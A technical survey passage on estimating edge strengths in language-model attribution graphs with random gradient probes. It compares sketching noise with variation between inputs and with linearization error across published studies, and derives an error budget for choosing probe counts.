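| Strength averaged over many texts | One plain probe per text | A few texts supply most of the strength |

Deflation is rarely worthwhile for an average over many texts, because each text has its own Jacobian and needs its own subspace.

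Computing signed edges exactly takes one backward pass per target or one forward product per source, whichever is fewer. A researcher who wants to find everything ten chosen features influence therefore needs only ten forward products through the frozen model, even if there are 7,500 targets. Each forward product gives the source's attribution at every token position, so researchers rarely need a sketch to find the strength of a single source's edge. Sketching saves compute mainly when both the sources and the targets number in the thousands and the researcher needs sums of squares rather than individual signed weights.

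## What have experiments with sketched gradients shown?

No published study appears to plot circuit overlap or edge-rank correlation against the number of probes, so the probe counts calculated so far are untested on real attribution graphs. Several studies measure how much circuits change when something else varies. Méloux and colleagues vary the settings of the circuit-finding method, Bayat Makou and colleagues vary the inputs, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies the ranking convention and the kind of object extracted. *Beyond Patching* ranks attention heads and MLP weights using the singular vectors of gradients, but computes those gradients exactly. The Local Interaction Basis and the context-attribution experiment of Liaw and colleagues used sketches, but neither compared a sketched ranking of edges with an exact one.

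The closest evidence comes from researchers who sketched gradients or Jacobians for other purposes.

### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples influenced a model's behaviour on a test example. A simple score is the dot product of the loss gradients for the training and test examples, both taken with respect to the model's parameters. Storing a full gradient for every training example takes too much memory, so researchers project each gradient to k random dimensions and take dot products of the projections. This is the same calculation as estimating signed edges from random projections, with k in place of m.

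*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) measured how large k has to be for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. It used the Pearson correlation between sketched and exact dot products, because comparing against retraining would have required fine-tuning at least 50 more models. The best sketches needed 1,024 dimensions for a correlation above 0.95, 4,096 for 0.98 and 8,192 for 0.99. A sketch built as a Kronecker product of small random matrices needed 16 times as many dimensions in each case, which fits the earlier warning against multiplying independent probes.

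If the noise variance falls as 1/k, as the theory predicts, raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 should take 5.3 times as many dimensions. The observed factor of eight is compatible with this, because Schioppa reports k only in powers of two.

The top of the ranking is less stable than these correlations suggest. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.95, the sketched and exact top 1 percent share about 67 percent of their members (a Jaccard index of 0.50). At a correlation of 0.99, the index is 0.74. Edge weights probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would make the top ranks more stable.

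The savings don't carry over to edges, for two reasons. First, edge vectors are already short. A sketch of 8,192 numbers is tiny compared with a gradient with one entry per parameter, but it is twice as wide as a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Second, one backward pass gives the full parameter gradient, and increasing k only means projecting that gradient to more dimensions, whereas in edge attribution each additional probe takes another pass through the model.

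Schioppa also tested a common alternative to sketching, keeping the exact gradient of one layer and ignoring the rest. In GPT-2, the correlation with the full dot product was 0.16 for the token embeddings, 0.38 for layer 6 and at most 0.90 for any layer. In BART, a model that rewrites text, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. A noisy estimate that covered all layers was better than an exact calculation for one layer. It should also be better for estimating a total over many layers, such as the combined strength of all edges out of a feature. This doesn't apply to single edges, because leaving a layer out of an attribution graph removes that layer's edges but doesn't affect the direct edges between the remaining nodes.

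*GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) compared scores computed from sketched gradients with the results of retraining. Its measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. The table gives the results for standard random projections. For GPT-2 small, k is the number of dimensions per layer.

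| Model | k | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 | 0.410, 0.425, 0.435 |
| ResNet9, an image classifier | 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 | 0.416, 0.450, 0.475 |
| Music Transformer | 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 | 0.291, 0.359, 0.401 |
| GPT-2 small | 256, 1,024, 4,096 | 0.119, 0.182, 0.234 |

Adding sketch dimensions barely improves the digit network's score, whereas GPT-2 small's score roughly doubles and is still rising at 4,096 dimensions. A sketch size tested on a small network may therefore be much too small for a language model.

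We can estimate how much of the remaining error in GPT-2 small comes from sketching. If reducing the number of sketch dimensions, k, only added noise, 1/score² plotted against 1/k would be a straight line. It would fall four times as much between the first two values of k as between the last two, and the measured ratio is 3.4. Extending the line to unlimited k gives a score of about 0.26. By this estimate, 256 dimensions achieve 45 percent of that score and 4,096 achieve 88 percent. Even a perfect sketch would predict the results of retraining only weakly, because most of the error has other sources.

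This estimate is rough because k affects more than the noise. Hu and colleagues multiply the projected gradients by the inverse of a matrix also built from projected gradients, and standard guarantees for random projections don't cover this step. Edge attribution doesn't include this step, so edge rankings could respond to k quite differently.

Hu and colleagues also tried keeping only a random subset of the gradient's entries. At the largest k, this worked about as well as a random projection for GPT-2 small (0.239 against 0.234) but did much worse for the Music Transformer (0.147 against 0.401). Sampling entries is therefore a risky way to save computation unless someone has tested it on that model.

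### Noise inside the backward pass

The sketches described so far start from a random vector and then run an exact backward pass. One can also add randomness inside the pass, as Oktay and colleagues did, by replacing the exact vector-Jacobian product at each layer with a random estimate that uses fewer computing resources. Bakong, Massoulié and colleagues (2026) analysed this as a way to make training more efficient in *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation*.

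They prove that the gradient stays unbiased and that its squared error at each layer consists of new noise from the estimate at that layer plus the error inherited from later layers, after the exact Jacobian has acted on it. Inherited error therefore fades or grows on the way back through the network, depending on whether the Jacobians shrink or stretch it.

For example, suppose every layer adds one unit of variance. If each Jacobian reduces the inherited variance by 10 percent, the total never exceeds 10 units. If each increases it by 10 percent, the total reaches about 200 units after 32 layers. In practice the total can grow faster, because a noisier gradient also produces more new noise at the next layer. In a transformer, the inherited variance is less likely to shrink because residual connections pass errors on unchanged.

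In a small network trained on handwritten digits, approximating only the last layer reduced accuracy more than approximating only the first. This makes sense because the backward pass begins at the last layer, so noise added there carries into the gradients of all earlier layers. For attribution graphs, this suggests that any approximation should come as late in the backward pass as possible, close to the source features.

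Bakong and colleagues also derive the unbiased low-rank estimate with the smallest error. It always keeps the largest singular directions and samples the others with probability proportional to their singular values, dividing each sampled direction by its probability. Suppose the singular values are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate can keep three directions. The optimal method keeps the first, picks two of the others at random, and doubles the values of those two. Its expected squared error is 4, compared with 13.3 for choosing three of the five at random. The heavy-tailed spectra of transformer Jacobians should make this advantage larger.

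The optimal estimate did not consistently beat simpler ones in larger networks. Bakong and colleagues suspect this is because they chose the directions at each layer without considering how later steps of the backward pass would change the error. In an image classifier and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they kept between 5 and 50 percent of the directions or coordinates in nearly all linear layers. They report that accuracy losses were limited even at small percentages, and that estimates that adapt to the data did better than uniform sampling.

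Training tolerates the noise from sketching because it averages gradients over many steps, and those gradients are already noisy from the random choice of training examples. An approximation that halves the computation per step saves computation overall as long as it adds less variance than the choice of examples does. Good test accuracy after training therefore doesn't imply that the individual gradients had their entries in the right order. An attribution graph of a single prompt has no noise from choosing examples, and no averaging over steps to reduce the noise from sketching.

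In *SUS backprop*, Pankov and Harik (2025) measured how much noise a language model's gradient gains when most attention links are randomly cut during the backward pass. Their method keeps a link with attention weight W with probability min(cW, 1) and divides each kept link by that probability. The constant c limits the average number of links kept per token and attention head. In OPT-125m, a small language model, a c of 25 to 30 cut about 99 percent of the attention links at a length of 2,000 tokens and raised the gradient's variance by only about 1 percent.

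That 1 percent is an average over all parameters and is relative to the variance between input texts, which can be large. A single edge can be much noisier. With c = 30, an attention link with a weight of 0.001 is kept in 3 percent of passes and is then 33 times too strong, so an edge that depends entirely on this link has a relative standard deviation of about 570 percent. A link with a weight above 1/30 is always kept and stays exact, so this method could work for graphs whose important edges follow strong attention. It would reduce the computation in each backward pass, whereas probes reduce the number of passes. Pankov and Harik did not measure whether the noise changes the result of a full training run.

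### Jacobian probes for compressing robot models

Akbari, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Q-WAM*, come closer to edge strengths because they square the results of random backward passes. They compress models that generate robot movements by rounding most numbers to 4 bits, and they keep the directions that most affect the movement at 16 bits. To find these directions in a layer, they estimate the average of J^T J, where J is the Jacobian of the final movement with respect to the layer's input:

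1. Draw a Gaussian vector with one entry for each of the 448 numbers that describe a movement.
2. Run one backward pass from it, which gives a gradient at every layer.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix.
4. Average these matrices over 12 probes for each of 10,919 inputs.
5. Keep the 32 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Estimating the matrices takes about 131,000 backward passes, whereas calculating them exactly would take 4.9 million. The compressed models' success rates on simulated tasks were at most 1.1 percentage points below those of the originals. In one model, the estimated matrices also predicted the damage from rounding a single layer, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 300 layers tested.

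Akbari and colleagues prefer Gaussian probes to Rademacher (random-sign) probes. They accept that random signs give a less noisy trace, but they want eigenvectors, and the error from random signs depends on how a direction lines up with the coordinate axes. For example, one random-sign probe measures the strength of the direction (1, 0) exactly, but for (1, 1)/√2 it returns either zero or twice the true value. A Gaussian probe has the same relative error in both directions, though its variance is larger than the random-sign probe's in both. With 131,000 passes, the choice probably makes little difference, and random signs remain the better option for ranking edge strengths.

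*Q-WAM* succeeded, but an attempt to sketch features in the Local Interaction Basis failed. These results are compatible because *Q-WAM* needs only the 32 strongest directions, while the Local Interaction Basis also has to identify the weakest ones. *Q-WAM* also averages over about 20 times as many inputs.

The trace of each matrix measures a layer's overall influence on the movement, so layers can be ranked by trace much as edges are ranked by strength. The traces of the 300 layers span more than six orders of magnitude, so neighbours in the ranking differ by about 5 percent on average. By the earlier formula for two edges, separating such neighbours takes roughly 5,000 probes. The experiment used far more, so most of its ranking should be stable if the inputs contribute about equally. With 12 probes on a single input, the error could be 41 percent, and the order of neighbouring layers would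 be close to random. Akbari and colleagues use the traces only to compare large parts of a model, which differ by factors of 10 to 10,000, so they don't need an accurate ranking.

### A circuit score from 4 to 12 probes

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, recommends far fewer probes. The proposed Effective-Information Consistency Score is meant to indicate whether a known circuit is working coherently on a given input. It is

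score = E/(1 + C)

C measures how far the circuit's activations are from what the Jacobians along its edges predict. E measures how much more information the whole circuit carries than its parts:

E = max(0, EI(whole) − Σ EI(parts)) / EI(whole), with EI(J) = ½ ln det(I + α J^T J)

I is the identity matrix and α is a scale the researcher chooses. When α is small, EI(J) is approximately α/2 times the sum of the squared entries of J, which measures edge strength. For a fast version of the score, Krasnovsky suggests 4 to 8 probes for each node's Jacobian and 8 to 12 for the whole circuit.

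With plain random signs, 12 probes can leave an error of 41 percent and 8 probes an error of 50 percent. The subtraction in E makes this worse. Suppose the whole circuit has a strength of 10 and each of its four parts has a strength of 2, so that E is 0.2. In the worst case, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5 around its true value of 2. By the normal approximation, the estimate is negative about a third of the time, which makes the score zero. Krasnovsky suggests using Hutch++ or a related method instead of plain probes, which would reduce the error considerably on a steep spectrum.

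A steep spectrum causes a different problem, because the approximation for small α fails when one singular value is large. With α = 1 and a single nonzero singular value of 10, EI(J) is 2.3, but the approximation gives 50.

The published test doesn't show whether so few probes are enough, because the accompanying code calculates all singular values exactly and uses no probes. The test uses an artificial circuit with six nodes of 32 dimensions each, and the score falls as expected when Krasnovsky adds noise to the circuit. Krasnovsky leaves tests on language models to future work and proposes comparing factual questions with prompts that induce false answers. Such a test should also score each circuit several times with new probes, because a low score could otherwise come from the sketch instead of the model.

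## How does sketching error compare with other errors in circuit discovery?

When a circuit is averaged over many inputs, sketching with ten or more probes per input usually adds less error than variation between inputs does. For a graph of one prompt, sketching can be the largest source of random error. Using a derivative to predict the effect of an intervention also introduces error, which more probes or inputs don't remove.

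### Variation between inputs

The effect of an edge depends on the input. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching each edge on each input, which requires neither probes nor derivatives. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other was Greater-Than, in which it has to produce a year later than the one in the prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. With EAP scores, the CV was often above 1.

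EAP scores generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger proportion, which made the CV higher. Sketching noise does not explain the higher CV, because EAP gives the same scores every time it runs on the same inputs.

To measure how much circuits vary, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and added subject-verb agreement as a third task. The resulting circuits had a mean pairwise Jaccard index of 0.561. Two sketched runs would differ that much at about eight probes, according to the earlier formula for top-K lists with b = 1.

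Paraphrasing the prompts instead gave a mean index of 0.799. The two averages cover different cases, because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject-verb agreement. On the five model-task combinations in both experiments, the bootstrap average is only 0.43. Surprisingly, rewording prompts changed the circuits less than resampling them did. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits also disagreed with the model on 66 percent of inputs in the bootstrap runs but only 16 percent in the paraphrasing runs. The experiments may therefore have differed in more than how they varied the data.

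Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of their eight combinations, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, and its circuit has a single edge.

The settings of the discovery method can matter even more than the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one Greater-Than circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit (the most typical one across settings). The two circuits have 10 and 28 edges, with 3 in common. One IOI circuit had an index of 0.071 with its median circuit, and those two have 9 and 6 edges, with 1 in common. With circuits this small, the index is sensitive to single edges. It also depends on their relative sizes. Even if the 10-edge circuit lay entirely inside the 28-edge one, their index would be only 0.36.

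### Edges that change sign

The choice of data sample can also change the sign of an edge's score. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the data. The share of edges with a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others was 9.1 percent in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5 percent in a Qwen-2.5 model on multiple-choice questions. They counted only edges whose mean score was not practically zero.

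The average sign of some of these edges may still be known. If an edge's mean is two standard errors from zero, a single sample gives the wrong sign only 2.3 percent of the time, but at least one of ten samples is wrong about 21 percent of the time. For weak edges, sketching can give the wrong sign more often than a single sample does in this example. With 100 probes on one prompt, an edge with 1 percent of its source's squared weight gets the wrong sign 16 percent of the time.

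Nikankin and colleagues filter out unstable edges with a confidence interval,

μ ± z · σ/√τ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an edge's score over τ bootstrap datasets. This interval is too narrow. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a whole dataset, so σ is itself the standard error, and dividing by √τ shrinks it a second time. With their ten datasets, the interval is about a third of the correct width. If the filter only requires the interval to exclude zero, more than half of the edges with no average effect would pass at a nominal confidence of 95 percent.

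The filter still improved the circuits' task performance in all six validation cases. But in four of the six, the circuits matched the full model's behaviour less closely, perhaps because the tested version of the filter favours edges that help performance.

### Resampling, rephrasing and single samples

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. A circuit can change because a new batch of data changes the scores, or because the model uses different parts for differently worded prompts. The circuit's faithfulness can also vary from one sample to the next.

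CEAP reduces resampling variance by improving on EAP-IG's score, and it requires no additional inputs. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first step and by 3 in the second, and the gradients are 2 and 1. EAP-IG gives 4 · 1.5 = 6, while CEAP gives 2 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 5. On samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from CEAP overlapped at least about as much as those from EAP-IG.

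Variance from rephrasing prompts is harder to reduce. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found much more overlap when they paraphrased prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase subject-verb prompts.

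Differences between inputs can also reflect real differences in what the model does. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scored the edges of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. Sun compared the rankings of all edges and found about five families of problems with similar rankings. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Averaging over all 64 kinds would give precise edge scores that might describe none of the families well. It is better to estimate edge scores separately for each template or problem type and average only within groups that have similar rankings.

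The third kind of variance is mostly harmless. For one subject-verb prompt, Wu and colleagues measured an unfaithfulness (the distance of faithfulness from 1) of 0.27 for a 31-edge circuit and about 80 for a larger one. Such large values occur when the full model scores nearly the same on the clean and corrupted prompts, because faithfulness divides by the difference between those scores. A sketched circuit can therefore do badly on such a prompt without having lost an important edge, so researchers should also check the difference in scores before normalization.

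### Linearization error

EAP predicts the effect of an intervention from a derivative. If the patch changes an activation by δ, the prediction is wrong by

error = ½ δ^T H δ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Suppose the metric is 2a − 0.5a² and the patch changes a from 0 to 2. The derivative at 0 is 2, so the predicted effect is 4, but the true effect is 4 − 2 = 2. The Hessian term is ½ · (−1) · 2² = −2, which accounts for the whole error. No number of probes would help, because an exact derivative gives the same wrong answer.

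*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this error for 14 combinations of model and task, mostly on attention heads. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects, with a median of 29 percent. As a rough comparison, the sketching error in an edge strength is at most 29 percent with 24 probes and at most 7 percent with about 360. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so keeping only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have excluded it.

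Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang therefore correct it with a Hessian-vector product, which takes one more backward pass and includes the response of the whole network. The correction reduced the error from 7.4 to 0.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, but only from 53 to 51 percent for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. For Pythia-410M on IOI, it raised the error from 22 to 47 percent because the patch was too large for a second-order approximation. Splitting that patch into five steps reduced the error to 18 percent.

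Linearization error can be scattered or systematic, and scatter alone can explain the slope of 0.53 that Syed and colleagues found for the best-fit line between their patching and attribution scores. Their R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and the slope of a best-fit line equals the correlation when the two sets of scores are equally spread out. Syed and colleagues instead interpreted the error as partly systematic, concluding from the slope that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

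Other evidence does show that part of the error is systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, averaged each attention head's error over 100 prompts. The sum of these averages was 81 to 96 percent as large as the sum of their absolute values, so nearly all of the error left after averaging had the same sign. If the signs were random, this figure would be a few percent.

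Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the errors recur on new prompts. They took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used each measured head's average error to correct its average score on 100 other prompts. On factual questions, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent, which would be impossible if the errors were mostly random from prompt to prompt. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52 percent. They had measured mainly heads with large attribution scores, and the errors on the measured prompts may not have been typical.

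The same paper contains a rare test of the sketching theory on a real language model. Zhang and colleagues estimated the diagonal of the Hessian with Rademacher probes, which has the same variance formula as the random sum of targets. Across 41 combinations of the number of heads and probes, the median ratio of observed to predicted squared error was 1.003. The error itself can be large. With all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the off-diagonal entries in the median head's row were together 77 times as large as its diagonal entry, so eight probes leave noise 27 times as large as the value being estimated.

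An attribution graph's signed edges have no linearization error within the frozen model, since that model is linear. Linearization error arises when a researcher uses an edge to predict an intervention's effect in the original model.

### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Low overlap doesn't always mean that two circuits work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data plus a control set. They repeated each extraction three times with newly sampled prompts. Pairs of circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.39 to 0.79, depending on the model. The mean for pairs from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower, so most of the differences came from repeating the extraction.

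They then tested what the differing edges do by adding the edges found in only one band to the core of edges found in all five conditions and measuring accuracy on every band. The added edges helped the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as they helped their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The test did detect specialization in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, but it covered only whole heads and MLPs, so it could have missed specialization among features or token positions.

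This makes the template result of Wu and colleagues less conclusive, because it is based mostly on overlap. They do report one functional failure, in which patching a circuit found on one prompt pushed the model towards the wrong verb form on another.

The differing edges in the copying experiment are mostly alternatives that work, because ACDC tested each edge by intervention. A false edge added by sketching has passed no such test, so it can't be assumed to be equally harmless. It is more like a random edge, and adding random edges in the same experiment improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 percent.

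Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the extractions, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Attribution graphs also seem to have a stable core. Palit and colleagues built graphs for 100 prompts per concept and found that the features most useful for predicting a linear probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, although the rest of the graph varied.

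### An error budget

The earlier variance formula, (V + W/m)/N, combines the errors from N inputs with m new probes on each. For an edge strength, both terms depend on the true mean strength μ and on the CV of the exact strength between inputs. The variance between inputs, V, is CV² · μ². The sketching variance of one probe, W, is at most twice the average squared strength, or 2(1 + CV²)μ². Dividing the total by μ² gives

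relative variance = (CV² + (2/m)(1 + CV²))/N

For 500 inputs with a CV of 1, the typical error is 10 percent with one probe per input, 7.7 percent with two, 5.3 percent with ten and 4.5 percent with exact strengths. Sketching and sampling inputs contribute equally to the error at 2(1 + CV²)/CV² probes per input, which is 10 for a CV of 0.5 and 4 for a CV of 1.

With one probe, the sketching term is more than twice the input term at any CV. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one probe per input added little error. This is therefore possible only if the attributions are concentrated at a few token positions, in which case the sketching error is below its maximum.

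Méloux and colleagues measured CVs for signed scores, and squaring the scores increases the CVs. For a normally distributed score, squaring raises a CV of 0.5 to 0.85 and a CV of 1 to 1.2. These higher values are more relevant to edge strengths, though a strength that depends on a few unusual inputs can have a much higher CV.

The formula also gives the best number of probes. Let c_f be the compute for the forward pass and other work done once per input, and c_b the compute for one backward pass. A budget C covers N = C/(c_f + m · c_b) inputs, and the relative variance is smallest at

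m = √(2(1 + CV²)/CV² · c_f/c_b)

Zhang and Wang assume that a forward pass takes about as much compute as a backward pass. A backward pass may take more in other implementations, so the table also covers the case where it takes twice as much as a forward pass. The percentages are reductions in variance relative to using one probe per input with the same total compute.

| CV of the strength | Best m, equal cost | Reduction | Best m, backward pass costs twice as much | Reduction |
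|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 43 percent | 10 | 27 percent |
| 0.5 | 3 | 21 percent | 2 | 9 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 10 percent | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 percent | 1 | 0 |

More inputs are therefore not always better than more probes. One probe per input is better than two only if

c_f/c_b < CV²/(1 + CV²)

The right side is always below 1, so if a forward pass takes at least as much compute as a backward pass, two probes are better than one for any CV, assuming the maximum sketching error. The gain is small for realistic CVs, so using one probe is rarely a serious mistake. More probes are clearly better when the strength barely varies between inputs, or when the researcher has already used all the available inputs.

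Linearization error adds a term that does not shrink with N. If a score has a recurring relative error β, the total squared error is the formula above plus β². With β = 0.29, a CV of 1 and one probe per input, the random error falls to β at about 60 inputs. At 500 inputs, β² makes up almost 90 percent of the total squared error, and removing all sketching noise would reduce the typical error only from 31 to 29 percent.

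| Source of error | More probes help | More inputs help |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Yes | Yes, with new probes for each input |
| Differences between inputs | No | Yes |
| Linearization | No | Only the part that varies between inputs |
| Settings of the discovery method | No | Not reliably |

### A graph of a single prompt

Attribution graphs usually describe one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images and text. It builds one graph per prompt, from which experts derive the circuit. If the conclusion concerns only that prompt, differences between inputs don't matter, but reducing the typical error of an edge strength to 10 percent can take 200 probes. Averaging over 500 inputs reached the same accuracy with one probe per input.

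If the researcher instead wants to draw conclusions about the behaviour in general, N is 1 and the error includes the input term again. With a CV of 1, the typical error is at least 100 percent, even if the graph is exact.

Researchers can create more inputs by rewording a prompt, but the average then describes all the wordings rather than the original prompt alone. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) builds attribution graphs for perturbed versions of prompts in three small models. It separates core nodes from variant ones by how much their activations change between versions. If those graphs were sketched, sketching noise could also make edges differ between versions, so researchers would need to sketch each version repeatedly before attributing the differences to the wording.

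### Separating sketching error from data error

A researcher can measure both errors by running at least two independent probes on every input and storing their estimates separately. This is another reason to prefer two probes to one. Let x and y be the two estimates for the same input.

1. Take the difference between x and y for each input, square it, and halve it. The average over inputs is the sketching variance W of one probe.
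2. Calculate the covariance of x and y across inputs. This is the variance V between inputs, because independent sketching errors average out of the product.
3. Average x and y for each input, then average over the N inputs. The result has variance (V + W/2)/N, of which W/2 comes from sketching.

For example, suppose four inputs give the pairs (8, 4), (2, 2), (6, 10) and (0, 0). The halved squared differences are 8, 0, 8 and 0, so W is 4. The covariance is about 10.7. Sketching therefore contributes 2 of 12.7, or 16 percent of the variance, so adding inputs would help much more than adding probes. A real test needs dozens of inputs, because estimates from single probes are very skewed.

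The same idea works for whole circuits. The researcher first repeats the discovery with the same inputs and new probes, then with new inputs and new probes. Suppose the Jaccard index is 0.80 in the first comparison and 0.56 in the second. If the circuits are of equal size, the fraction of edges that differ is 0.11 in the first comparison and 0.28 in the second. If the errors are independent and the edge strengths follow a power law near the cutoff, the squared fractions due to probes and inputs add up to the squared total. New inputs alone would then change √(0.28² − 0.11²) = 0.26 of the edges, so even unlimited probes would raise the index only from 0.56 to 0.59.

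A bootstrap over stored estimates takes no further passes through the model, but it measures sketching error together with the error from the choice of inputs, because each input's estimate already contains its sketching error. A researcher who reports only the bootstrap index of a sketched circuit could mistake sketching noise for instability in the data.

Repeat runs don't reveal linearization error, because it recurs in every run. To measure it, researchers have to patch some edges exactly and compare the results with the edges' scores. The edges should come from all parts of the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues measured only the neurons with the largest scores and used the median error of those neurons to correct the others, the total error rose in eight of nine settings. Sampling 32 to 64 neurons from across the whole ranking was enough to get most of the improvement.
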